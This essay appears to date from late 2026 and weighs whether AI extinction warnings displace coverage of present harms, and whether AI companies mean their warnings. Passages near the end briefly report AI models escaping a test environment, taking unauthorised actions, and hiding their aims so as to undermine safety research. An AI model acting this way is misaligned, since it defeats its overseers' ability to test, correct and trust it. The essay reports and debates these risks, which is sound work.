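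Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used the same database and period to look more closely at six countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. This time GPT-4o found negative impacts in 12,385 of 31,252 articles and sorted them into seven categories from MIT's repository of AI risks. It did much better, scoring 0.90 against 300 impacts the researchers labelled by hand. Of the American articles on negative impacts, 37.3% covered socioeconomic and environmental harm, 31.1% covered malicious use, and 20.0% covered "AI system safety, failures, & limitations".

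That 20.0% includes articles about extinction, but also about chatbots whose safeguards break easily and programs that don't work, so it is not the share of doom coverage. Within this category, left-leaning American outlets tended to write about unreliable products, and right-leaning ones about mass harm and loss of control. The 27-country study has a similar pattern, with existential risk in 9.1% of right-leaning outlets' articles on harms and 6.8% of left-leaning outlets'. The two studies share a team, a database and a period, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent studies would be.

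A smaller and more careful count covers the period before ChatGPT. For *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) had three graduate students code 208 articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022, all with AI in the headline or first paragraph. Of these, 53% mentioned AI's shortcomings, 25% mentioned bias or inequality, and about 20% mentioned surveillance or privacy. Only a few mentioned the end of humanity, and just five mentioned mass unemployment, which later became one of the public's main worries about AI.

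The study was published in 2026, but the articles it covers end five months before ChatGPT's launch, so it can't show how the warnings of 2023 affected coverage. It is useful as a baseline because it shows that leading American newspapers were already writing regularly about AI's failures and biases. A fall in that coverage after 2023 would be evidence for the critics. Nobody seems to have coded the same three newspapers in the same way for a later year.

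A study of newspapers in three countries covers the first wave of warnings, but it concerns how reporters wrote about AI, not how often they wrote about each harm. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, João Magalhães and Rik Smit examined coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, and treated its arrival as unavoidable and only its course as uncertain.

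Magalhães thinks this served the large technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance to the way companies are introducing AI. On this view, the coverage crowds out the option of refusing the technology, and counting topics would not reveal that. For example, a story about biased hiring software counts as coverage of a present harm even if its writer assumes that every employer will soon use such software.

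### Shares, numbers and prominence

The number of stories on a topic can rise sharply while its share of coverage falls, though a falling share is often taken as a sign that the topic is being displaced. Suppose news outlets publish 1,000 articles on AI's harms in one year, 500 of them about societal risks such as job losses. The next year they publish 3,000, of which 1,200 are about societal risks. The share has fallen from 50% to 40%, but the number has risen by 140%.

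News coverage of AI grew after the launch of ChatGPT. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examined 5,846 articles published in the six months before and after the launch by 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. The share containing language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, which works out to an increase from about 50 articles a month to about 377.

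Two annotators each read 400 of these sentences, half from before the launch and half from after, to see what the danger was. The first judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the second in 31% and 67.5%. Vague threats, such as "AI risks" with no further explanation, rose from 13% to 28% for the first annotator and from 16% to 30.5% for the second. If the remaining sentences about danger from AI named a particular danger, their share grew too, from 22% to 36% for the first annotator and from 15% to 37% for the second. Many of these were about fraud and abuse. Reports of specific harms were therefore increasing, both in number and as a share, in the same months that vague alarm about AI spread fastest.

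The articles run to 31 May 2023, so they cover the period of the pause letter but only about a day of reaction to the extinction statement. The researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages and so exaggerate the rise.

Growth in the number of stories doesn't refute the crowding-out claim either, because there might have been 1,500 stories on societal risks instead of 1,200 without the articles about extinction. A comparison between newspapers would provide good evidence of displacement if the papers that gave the most space to the extinction statement published fewer stories about other AI harms in the following weeks, while papers that ignored it published as many as before.

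A topic's share of coverage matters more where space is fixed. A magazine has one cover, and most readers will finish only a few articles about AI in a week. This is the best part of the case made by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who researches how the media cover technology. She writes in her Freethink essay, *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, that TIME put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover in June 2023. A Guardian writer reported that his article on worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as the one on best cases. Ian Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read piece on the Financial Times website the day it appeared.

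Prominence on this scale could give existential articles a much larger share of the reading than their number suggests. If every existential article in the 27-country sample had five times as many readers as every non-existential article on AI's harms, 7.2% of the articles would account for about 28% of the reading, which is still a minority.

However, the Guardian comparison was between frightening and hopeful forecasts, so it doesn't show how stories about extinction compete with an investigation of wrongful arrests. Weiss-Blatt's most striking example also fits the crowding-out claim badly. A New York Times story reported that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had tried to break up the reporter's marriage, and Microsoft's chief technology officer called the story one of the most read in the paper's history. It was about a product behaving badly while a customer was using it, and it evidently found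 readers easily.

Weiss-Blatt also complains that reporters rarely explain who is behind the warnings. She traces much of the organised concern about extinction to two overlapping movements. The rationality movement grew around the web forum LessWrong and aims to improve reasoning. Effective altruism tries to direct charity where it does the most good. She says that three rich donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, funded the spread of hundreds of organisations devoted to the risk, and that the Future of Life Institute received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021. She wants journalists to ask who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for the work.

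These are good questions, and they apply equally to people who say there is nothing to fear, some of whom have invested heavily in AI companies. The answers can help a reader decide whether to look for bias, but they can't show whether the warning is correct. Readers most need to know that, and a newspaper that printed only the funding history would leave it out.

Product announcements may take up more space in the news than extinction does. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, cites Weiss-Blatt's finding that some journalism emphasizes extinction and so diverts attention from discrimination and environmental damage. But he concludes that most coverage is instead uncritical. In a 2018 study of British news, nearly 60% of articles about AI were tied to industry products, initiatives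 or announcements, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. A review of 30 studies found that coverage was largely positive and presented AI mainly as an economic matter.

Most of that research predates ChatGPT, and coverage has become more critical since. But the figures from Vicsek and colleagues show why sources matter so much. Benefits outweighed costs in 71% of articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, compared with 12% of articles that quoted nobody with a stake. An editor who wants more reporting on present harms might get further by requiring an outside source for every product story than by cutting back on stories about extinction.

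All of these counts stop by October 2024, before extinction returned to the headlines in September 2026. On 11 September, AFP's *Doomsday tech* (2026) asked whether AI could really kill us all. Lennard restated the distraction claim on 14 September. On 22 September, Linehan (2026) complained in an Irish Times media column, *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, that the coverage left readers uncomfortably short on answers. No count for those weeks seems to exist yet, and such a surge could have displaced other stories even if the 2023 coverage didn't.

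### Laws and grants since 2023

In October 2023 Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, warned that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". The record for 2023 is fairly clear on both resources and legislative attention.

President Biden's executive order on AI appeared at the end of the same month, after half a year of warnings about extinction. It addressed bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement, and Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills on workers' rights, privacy, deepfakes and election interference. Introducing a bill takes little effort and most bills never pass, so these are better evidence of which issues legislators wanted to be seen addressing than of what they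 did about them.

The British government's AI Safety Summit, held that November, is the clearest example in the critics' favour. Three of its four roundtables on risk concerned misuse, loss of control and similar dangers, which left one for democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers argued that existing international and national processes were better suited to bias and misinformation. That was reasonable if ministers kept giving those processes their time, but otherwise the summit's priorities crowded those issues out.

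Funding for work on AI's present harms increased. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. It also raised its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. Timnit Gebru, one of the four scholars who answered the pause letter, founded the institute. On 1 November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, but did not say over what period.

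Google searches mostly followed the same pattern. Searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were higher after the warnings of spring 2023 than in the months before, though interest in autonomous weapons fell. In a regression that controls for general interest in AI, more searches about existential risk went with slightly fewer about copyright and slightly more about the Algorithmic Justice League. Most of the other associations were indistinguishable from zero. The regression assumes that no other event drove both kinds of search, which is hard to believe given how much happened in 2023, and many searches for "copyright" have nothing to do with AI.

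These indicators make it very unlikely that support for work on present harms suddenly collapsed, but they are much weaker evidence about slower effects. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so they may have decided on some of the August 2023 awards before the extinction statement. A handful of recipients also can't represent a whole field. And if grants for preventing extinction grew faster than grants for work on present harms, the share going to present harms fell. Whether that matters depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. A donor who gives to prevent extinction might otherwise have paid for malaria nets rather than audits of hiring software.

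Laws of both kinds have passed since then. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk in 2024 but signed a milder one in 2025, which requires developers of the largest models to publish how they handle such risks. Within weeks he also signed a law requiring safeguards in companion chatbots, so in this case work on catastrophic risk did not prevent a law on another harm. A proper test would involve sorting every AI bill from 2023 to 2026 by the harm it addressed and whether it passed, then checking whether legislatures that debated catastrophic risk passed fewer laws on bias, fraud or chatbots than similar ones that didn't.

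The balance of funding may soon change. In March 2026 the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic employees were planning to give away billions, which could greatly increase funding for non-profits aligned with effective altruism. Anthropic itself has donated $20 million to Public First Action, part of the main political fundraising operation for AI safety, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*. That donation is about fifteen times the Ford Foundation's 2023 grant to the Algorithmic Justice League.

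Spending of that size could draw attention away from present harms even if no one cut a grant for work on them. An organisation with more staff can send more witnesses to hearings and draft more bills, and busy legislators may rely on what they are given. But the same organisation might lobby for audits and liability rules that help with both present and future harms, so the sums alone don't show whether present harms are being neglected. Comparing the witness lists of legislative hearings over several years would be more informative.

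### What reached voters in November 2026

Electricity bills were the AI issue that American campaigns took up most visibly in 2026. MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) carries an NPR analysis of records from the advertising-data firm AdImpact. Between January and August, campaigns and outside groups in races for governor, the House and the Senate spent more than $45 million on advertisements that mentioned data centres. Spending in support of the two parties was nearly equal. The number of these advertisements rose from a handful in January to more than 110 in July and about 164 in August. Most argued that data centres get too many tax breaks and push up the price of power.

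AdImpact labels each advertisement with up to three issues. Its *2026 Ad Messaging Snapshot* (2026) reports that broadcast advertisements labelled as about data centres had cost $7.6 million by late August. This was 0.25% of all the spending AdImpact had labelled by issue, which put data centres 43rd out of 78 issues. Democrats accounted for 73% of the data centre spending.

Both figures can be right, because NPR counted any mention, while AdImpact counted broadcast advertisements in which data centres were one of the main subjects. More than half of the Republican money in NPR's count went to Georgia, where several advertisements in the party's primary for governor used data centres to suggest that a candidate was corrupt. Such advertisements probably explain much of the difference between the two party splits. Counts of news stories have the same weakness, since an article that mentions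 extinction only in its last paragraph can count as much as one devoted to it.

Other subjects were far more common. According to the Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living*, 57% of airings of federal campaign advertisements featured President Trump. Candidates also talked about AI's effect on jobs and children's use of chatbots, but data centres are the AI issue with published spending totals.

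The results were lopsided where voters faced a question about AI directly. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, counts 41 local ballot measures on data centres across ten states, 40 of which went against the industry. She also cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That figure is harder to interpret because the question combined AI with data centres and voters could call any number of issues a major factor. Jain's poll limited voters to two issues, and few chose AI.

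Analysts disagree about how much AI affected the larger races. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credits the Democrats' victories partly to growing anxiety about AI and technology. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thinks AI decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. The later *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) suggests that AI mattered indirectly, through the economy and a sense that government serves the wealthy. The ballot measures are consistent with all three accounts, because they show what voters thought of data centres but not why they preferred one Senate candidate to another.

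Political groups focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the elections, by Gage's count. Groups close to the technology industry spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that favour AI safety or campaign against the industry on populist grounds spent $44.4 million. The second figure combines two movements, so it doesn't show how much went to preventing extinction and how much to opposing data centres or protecting jobs.

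The order of events matters for the claim that doom talk crowds out concern about present harms. Advertisements about data centres were already multiplying by July and August, so the surge of extinction coverage in September can't have caused the increase. The surge also didn't prevent the votes in November, which came within two months of some of the most alarming AI news so far. Concern about a present harm grew throughout the year and persisted after the surge. It might have grown more without the warnings, but there was little room to improve on 40 out of 41.

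In the earlier news counts, environmental harm appeared in under 2% of articles on AI's harms between 2022 and 2024, yet two years later data centers, with their demand for energy and water, had become a campaign issue in both parties. People notice higher electricity prices and plans to build next door without reading about them in the news. Residents interviewed for PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* also complained about noise, water and the value of their homes.

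Other present harms are much harder to notice. A job applicant rejected by biased software usually never finds out about the bias, and the workers who filter disturbing material for AI companies often live in another country. Neither group can count on a ballot measure, so they depend on reporters, researchers and officials, the people whose time is most limited, to discover the harm and pursue it. If warnings of extinction do crowd out attention to other problems, they are more likely to crowd out attention to these harms than to electricity prices. A count that puts all present harms in one category would miss that effect.

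## Whether AI companies believe their own warnings

Much of the news coverage of AI extinction risk in September 2026 repeated warnings from people who build AI. Critics had long suspected that such warnings were advertising. In June, Newport argued that the companies were at fault whether or not they meant the warnings. Since then, a resignation, an open letter and a stock-market filing have made it hard to believe that the warnings are just an act.

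### Newport's argument

Newport, in *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, which the New York Times published on 17 June 2026, complains that AI companies solemnly describe the harm their models will cause "while acting helpless to do anything about it". He calls this doom trolling. One of his examples is Altman, who has compared OpenAI's work to the development of the atomic bomb, and who marked the release of GPT-5 with a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon in Star Wars. The argument has four steps:

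1. Some AI companies warn that what they are building could cause disaster, and carry on building it.
2. Each of them either believes the warning or does not.
3. A company that believes it must stop at once, and use all its resources to make its rivals stop too. Any other response would be "monstrous".
4. A company that does not believe it is profiting from the anxiety of millions of people, which is just as bad.

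The company is therefore in the wrong whether or not it believes its warnings. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan had already argued in 2023 that executives who feared extinction should shut their data centres. Newport also faulted those who don't fear it, so a company can't avoid blame by admitting that it exaggerated.

He was responding to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 4 June report on how much of its AI development the company has handed to its model, Claude. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic wrote that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

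The report also describes a test of research judgement. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

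Anthropic described three possible futures. In the first, which it thought unlikely, progress stalls. In the second, which is where it thought things were heading, AI does most of the work while people still choose the research. In the third, AI designs its own successors, and the rare faults in today's models could compound "until we lose control of them".

Anthropic wrote that a slowdown would probably be good if it were possible, but that a pause by one company would mainly change who was in front. It expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Public reaction centred on what looked like a call for a worldwide pause, but Newport points out that Anthropic had not called for one.

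This promise goes further than the shrug that Newport describes, but the company may never have to keep it, because companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and each would need a way to check on the others. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa put the chance of a slowdown at zero and doubted that the call was genuine.

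Newport asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its F-150 trucks might soon burst into flames, and that the company could do nothing about it because automotive technology was too important to slow down. He writes that no consumer product company would behave like that. He wants AI companies to explain whom their products are for, justify the benefits, and take full responsibility for any harm. He also wants the government to make its voluntary risk assessments of new AI models compulsory.

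The comparison is a good answer to the pose of helplessness, since Anthropic chooses what it builds. But if Ford had evidence of fires, we would want it to announce them and recall the trucks, so the example is a case against continued production, not against the announcement. The warnings also differ because people already drive the F-150, while Anthropic was writing mostly about systems it had not yet built.

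Newport changed the example in a second New York Times essay, which the Catalan newspaper Ara (2026) republished in September. In the June version, Ford admits to a defect and keeps selling. In the new one, Ford's cars are already catching fire, but its chief executive talks about how unprepared we are for flying cars. This version repeats the crowding-out claim, because the company is changing the subject.

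Newport's *Dear AI Companies*, published on his website, gave a shorter account of the June argument. One reader objected that it could have been written about oil companies in the 1970s, which knew that their business posed grave risks to humanity and went to great lengths to conceal this. Another reader replied that AI companies do the reverse, though presumably with the same aim of raising the value of their shares.

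The oil companies show that a firm can believe in a danger and carry on for the money. They also show that silence can be worse than doom trolling, since nobody can regulate a danger they haven't heard of. Newport wants AI companies to "affirm that they have no intention of causing existential damage". A company that privately put the risk of extinction at 10% could truthfully say this, because it doesn't intend to kill anyone, but the statement would still mislead people about the risk.

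Other replies to Newport's essay depended on whom the writer distrusted. *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026), a blog post, called it essential reading. Edroso, in *The EmpAIre Strikes Back*, counted it among the counterattacks AI's advocates were making in the prestige press. Edroso is partly right, although Newport wants stricter rules than most advocates do. Newport ends by praising an OpenAI paper because it reads like the overoptimistic marketing that technology companies used to produce, but optimistic claims can also be exaggerated, and they are no easier to check.

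### The case for a careful company in the lead

When critics say that AI companies should stop if they believe their own warnings, the companies usually answer that someone will build the technology anyway, so it is better for a careful developer to lead than a careless one. Jacob Coxon, an engineer who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that staff there understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival will act as responsibly as they will (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

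A company that believes its own warning may have good reason to continue if a careless rival would lead without it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% with the careful company in the race and would be 12% without it. Stopping would then make things worse. But if the company's presence makes everyone hurry, and the chance would be 8% without it, the company should stop. Nobody can measure these probabilities, and the company makes money only if it decides to stay.

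Some people who fear extinction reject the theory for this reason. Mikhail Samin argues on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic's participation brings disaster closer and makes it more likely, and that nobody should work on making its models more capable. Every company in the race can also invoke the theory, but they can't all be the most careful. The technology writer Molly White, in *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, quotes a commentator who thinks Anthropic really believes it is the only company sufficiently worried about superintelligence, and that this belief "excuses decision after decision".

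Newport's reply focuses on China, which the companies often cite as the rival they have to beat. He writes that geopolitical risk is for the government to handle, and that another country's willingness to do something bad doesn't give a company the right to do something similar. By his account, when American biotechnology companies worried about genetic engineering in the 1990s, they lobbied Congress and international bodies to limit the worst uses rather than rushing to clone humans before China could. In *Doom Trolling* (2026), a PBS interview from 26 June, he added that no accepted principle of product safety lets a firm sell something harmful because a foreign firm sells it too.

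The cloning comparison counters the excuse that somebody else would do it anyway. It is less effective against the claim that a careful developer reduces the danger. Cloning a human first would not have protected anyone from clones made in China, but a company that leads in AI might set safety standards that others copy, or find faults in time to warn them. The biotechnology companies also continued genetic engineering while asking for limits on it, much as Anthropic has asked for regulation. The important difference is that, according to Newport, they avoided the particular thing they wanted to prevent.

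In September, Newport proposed something closer to the biotechnology example. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he asks the companies to stop extending one kind of system, agents that have hacking tools and few safety checks and that run for days without supervision. He thinks this would cost them almost none of their projected revenue, because customers mostly want other things.

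A company could follow this advice and remain a leading seller of AI, so the argument about careless rivals is a weaker objection to it. But Anthropic evidently disagrees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus the company filed in October as a plan to achieve recursive self-improvement, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. If that reading is right, Anthropic considers the dangerous part of its research to be the core of its business.

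### What companies gain and lose by warning

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, lists several rewards for alarm in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. Alarm can burden competitors with regulation, interest investors, attract free attention, and let a company present its own product as the safe one. He also describes how a person gradually becomes more alarmist. People praise a mild warning and praise a stronger one more, and then the person feels obliged to stay consistent with what he has said. Someone who has been through this may believe every word even though the rewards did much to form the belief, so he doesn't fit either side of Newport's choice between belief and cynicism.

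Altman has accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". He runs its main competitor and has often warned about AI himself, so his remark is poor evidence about Anthropic's motives. It does suggest that people in the industry think fear can help sell AI.

Some critics found the timing of the June report suspicious. On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. The report on self-improvement followed three days later. In *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, Nolan (2026) mentioned the company's valuation of almost $1 trillion alongside the warning. Newport's explanation is that investors care a little less about present revenue if they think a company may be producing the most powerful tool ever built.

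However, Newport (2026) has used the same IPO to explain the opposite behaviour. *Is the AI Doom Fever Breaking?*, a podcast episode from 7 May, argued that doomsday talk was bad for business and that the companies were dropping it partly because they planned to sell shares. He told PBS that their leaders had spent months predicting the end of white-collar work, softened this in the spring, around the time they began talking to bankers, and then turned to superintelligence.

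A coming share sale is not a very good explanation for why companies issue warnings or why they stop if it is used to explain both. Perhaps investors dislike talk of unemployment because it invites political trouble, and like talk of self-improving AI because it promises enormous power. That is a narrower claim than saying that predictions of doom are good for business, and nobody has tested it.

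The evidence on recruitment is better. Newport says that fear of AI is so common among top engineers in San Francisco that talking in those terms helps a company hire them. Samin, who shares the fear, makes the same complaint, saying that Anthropic's public statements attract people from the rationality and effective altruism movements. He says dozens of them now build more capable models there because they want Anthropic to lead, though they would refuse the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If he is right, a reputation for worrying about extinction has brought Anthropic skilled staff whom its rivals could not hire.

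Sacks, the investor who advises President Trump, has suggested that Anthropic spreads fear to obtain rules that would hold back smaller competitors. In June 2026, Anthropic released a version of its Claude Mythos model with safeguards, after describing the model as too dangerous for general release. The administration put Anthropic's own new models on an export-control list, and the company had to disable access for a time. Newport thinks the White House may have felt duped, because Anthropic had persuaded it that the model was extraordinarily dangerous and then sold it to the public a few weeks later. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that there was certainly regulatory risk.

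A policy that backfires may still have been intended to benefit its backers. But the episode makes regulatory capture look like a risky strategy, because a company that urges the government to fear AI can't control how the government acts on that fear.

Anthropic has also lost business by refusing to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. By September the Defense Department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work elsewhere, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. This suggests that the company will give up business for some of its principles, but it doesn't show what its leaders believe about extinction.

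The warnings have not obviously helped with the public either. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described the AI companies in September as "in full panic" over how many people dislike AI and despise data centres. Business customers may react differently, since a bank could prefer a supplier that worries about what its models might do even if the bank doesn't believe in extinction. Ortutay (2026) observes in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic courts business customers by stressing how seriously it takes safety.

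### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced his departure in a post on X in early September, after about three years in AI research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said that people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt."

He had a good argument for his own sincerity. He told Axios, according to The Next Web, that he left Anthropic after about four months, two months before his equity would have vested. He therefore gave up his shares and had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so even a small holding might have been worth a lot.

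His sacrifice is weaker evidence of what the people he left behind believe. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes his claim that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. The claim rests on his account of private conversations, but if it is true, their public warnings understate what they believe, whereas advertising usually exaggerates.

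Two of his former colleagues supported him in public. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that he also called the risk from current models low. He feared what might follow from recursive self-improvement.

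Samuel Marks, another safety researcher at the company, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, and that senior staff worry about this more than junior staff do. In his account, commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors stop the companies from giving it up. He also said researchers have only methods that "can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

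Hubinger and Marks still worked at Anthropic, so unlike Coxon they had not given up their jobs to say this. But saying publicly that their employer was building something it did not know how to control would be a strange way to promote the share sale, and Sacks responded by demanding a pause in the IPO pending an investigation. A stronger reason for caution is that both men chose careers in AI safety, and people who do that are likely to be more worried than their colleagues. Marks's remark about senior staff would be more convincing if a survey of those staff supported it.

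Like Alexander, the AI researcher David Krueger points out that the fear is older than the companies. In testimony to Canadian members of parliament, published by openparliament.ca, he called the idea that it is a corporate publicity stunt "demonstrably false", though he acknowledged that executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product.

Two months before Coxon resigned, employees across the leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" automated AI development. The letter followed reports that two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment. Press counts of the signatures range from more than 1,100 to roughly 1,400. According to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the signers included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

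It is unlikely that so many people at rival firms signed the letter as part of a pretence that mainly benefits their employers. But signing required little of them, because the letter called for government action and did not commit anyone to stop working. This is consistent with a sincere wish for a slowdown that nobody wants to begin alone, and it would also suit a large company that expected to help design the rules.

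The companies' behaviour that summer was just as mixed. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models. On 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, but in early September Pachocki called the race towards self-improving AI risky and favoured voluntary steps and binding rules to slow it.

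Newport would call this monstrous if the fear is real. It may be monstrous, but it is also what we would expect from frightened people under commercial pressure, which is how Marks explained it. A company can employ both a researcher who writes a warning because he believes it and a manager who times its publication to suit a share sale. In that case, the question of whether "the company" believes the warning has no single answer.

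Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 with a very similar complaint, which got 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg suggests that anger about data centres had since made people more receptive. He also cites the "availability cascade", in which a claim comes to seem more plausible just because people keep hearing it. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against his claims.

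### What Anthropic told investors

If AI companies predict doom to impress investors, a prospectus is an obvious place to look for such predictions. Companies that sell shares in the United States must describe the risks to the buyer's money. They also have a reason to list every danger they can think of, because an investor who loses money may sue over one they left out. Listing a risk is therefore weak evidence that the company expects it to happen, though how the company words it can be more revealing.

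Before Anthropic's S-1 filing became public, journalists wondered how lawyers would word the risk of extinction. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* included a joke version in which the company could give no guarantee against the collapse of civilisation. The State of AI, a website about the industry, predicted that Anthropic would describe catastrophe in terms of regulation, reputational damage and legal liability.

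The filing appeared on 26 October, and the prediction was about half right. Anthropic did mention extinction. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by outsiders that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also warned that AI systems might take harmful actions "independently and at scale without human intervention".

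Much of the rest concerned the business. Ortutay reports that a serious accident with any company's AI could set off a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company doubts whether the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophe. The company also says it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned, because they have become better at concealing their aims. The models also do a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned one could undermine that work.

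Reporters emphasized the length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing. It filled 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's section at 69,800 words and the one Meta wrote before its own IPO at 15,600. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, wrote 50,400. The length of a risk section probably has more to do with lawyers than with how much a company fears its technology.

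Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes the risk of extinction seriously, was struck by how little Anthropic said about it. He found that the company mentioned existential risk briefly and only in the passive voice, and described most of the problems of controlling AI in ordinary-sounding language. In his view, the company wanted to claim a great mission but also to "sound as much as possible like a normal company". It also made clear that it would not slow down alone.

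Anthropic's filing differs greatly from what its people say elsewhere. Hubinger wrote that "we" believe AI could kill everyone, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. The filing attributes concerns to unnamed people. If talk of extinction were valuable to investors, we would expect more of it in the document they read most closely, although fear of lawsuits may have kept the wording dull.

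Anthropic did emphasise AI's power. In a letter to shareholders, the founders wrote that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". Elsewhere in the filing, the company predicted that AI would transform the economy more than electricity or the internet had. Ortutay thinks the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. This supports a modest version of the promotion claim, in which investors put in money because the technology is powerful and tolerate the danger as a sign of that power.

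Extinction is also an odd thing to warn an investor about, because it would destroy everything else she could buy. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, whoever builds it. Selling her Anthropic shares and buying government bonds would not protect her, since the bonds would be worthless too. She can ignore that outcome and consider only what the shares will earn if people survive. A warning about the Pentagon or unused data centres, however, gives her a reason to buy something else. A company can therefore warn of human extinction without lowering its share price much, as long as investors don't expect the warning to bring lawsuits or a ban.

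### Newport's shift from marketing to ideology

Newport has put more emphasis on Silicon Valley's culture since the June essay, though he had already traced doom talk to its rationality movement in the May podcast. He had also suggested before the essay that Anthropic deserved a Nobel Prize in marketing for one of its launches. The June essay presented belief and self-interest as the two possibilities and listed several commercial motives. Nine days later, he told PBS that he didn't know which motive mattered most, then said that the culture of Silicon Valley explained more than any of them.

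By September, Newport had largely settled on ideology as the explanation for the companies' warnings. In the essay that Ara republished, he describes how the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and his followers came to see uncontrolled superintelligence as the gravest threat to humanity. Yudkowsky introduced two founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, who became the company's first major investor. Altman has credited Yudkowsky with doing more than anyone else to accelerate general AI. Newport concludes that alarming statements from Altman and Amodei don't necessarily mean that they have found new evidence of danger, because people in these circles have always talked this way.

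After Coxon's resignation, Newport went further and wrote that the companies were "acting outside market interest". He still thinks pressure from a coming IPO may play a part, but says conversations with people connected to the companies have persuaded him that their commitment to futurist ideas drives much of their irresponsible behaviour.

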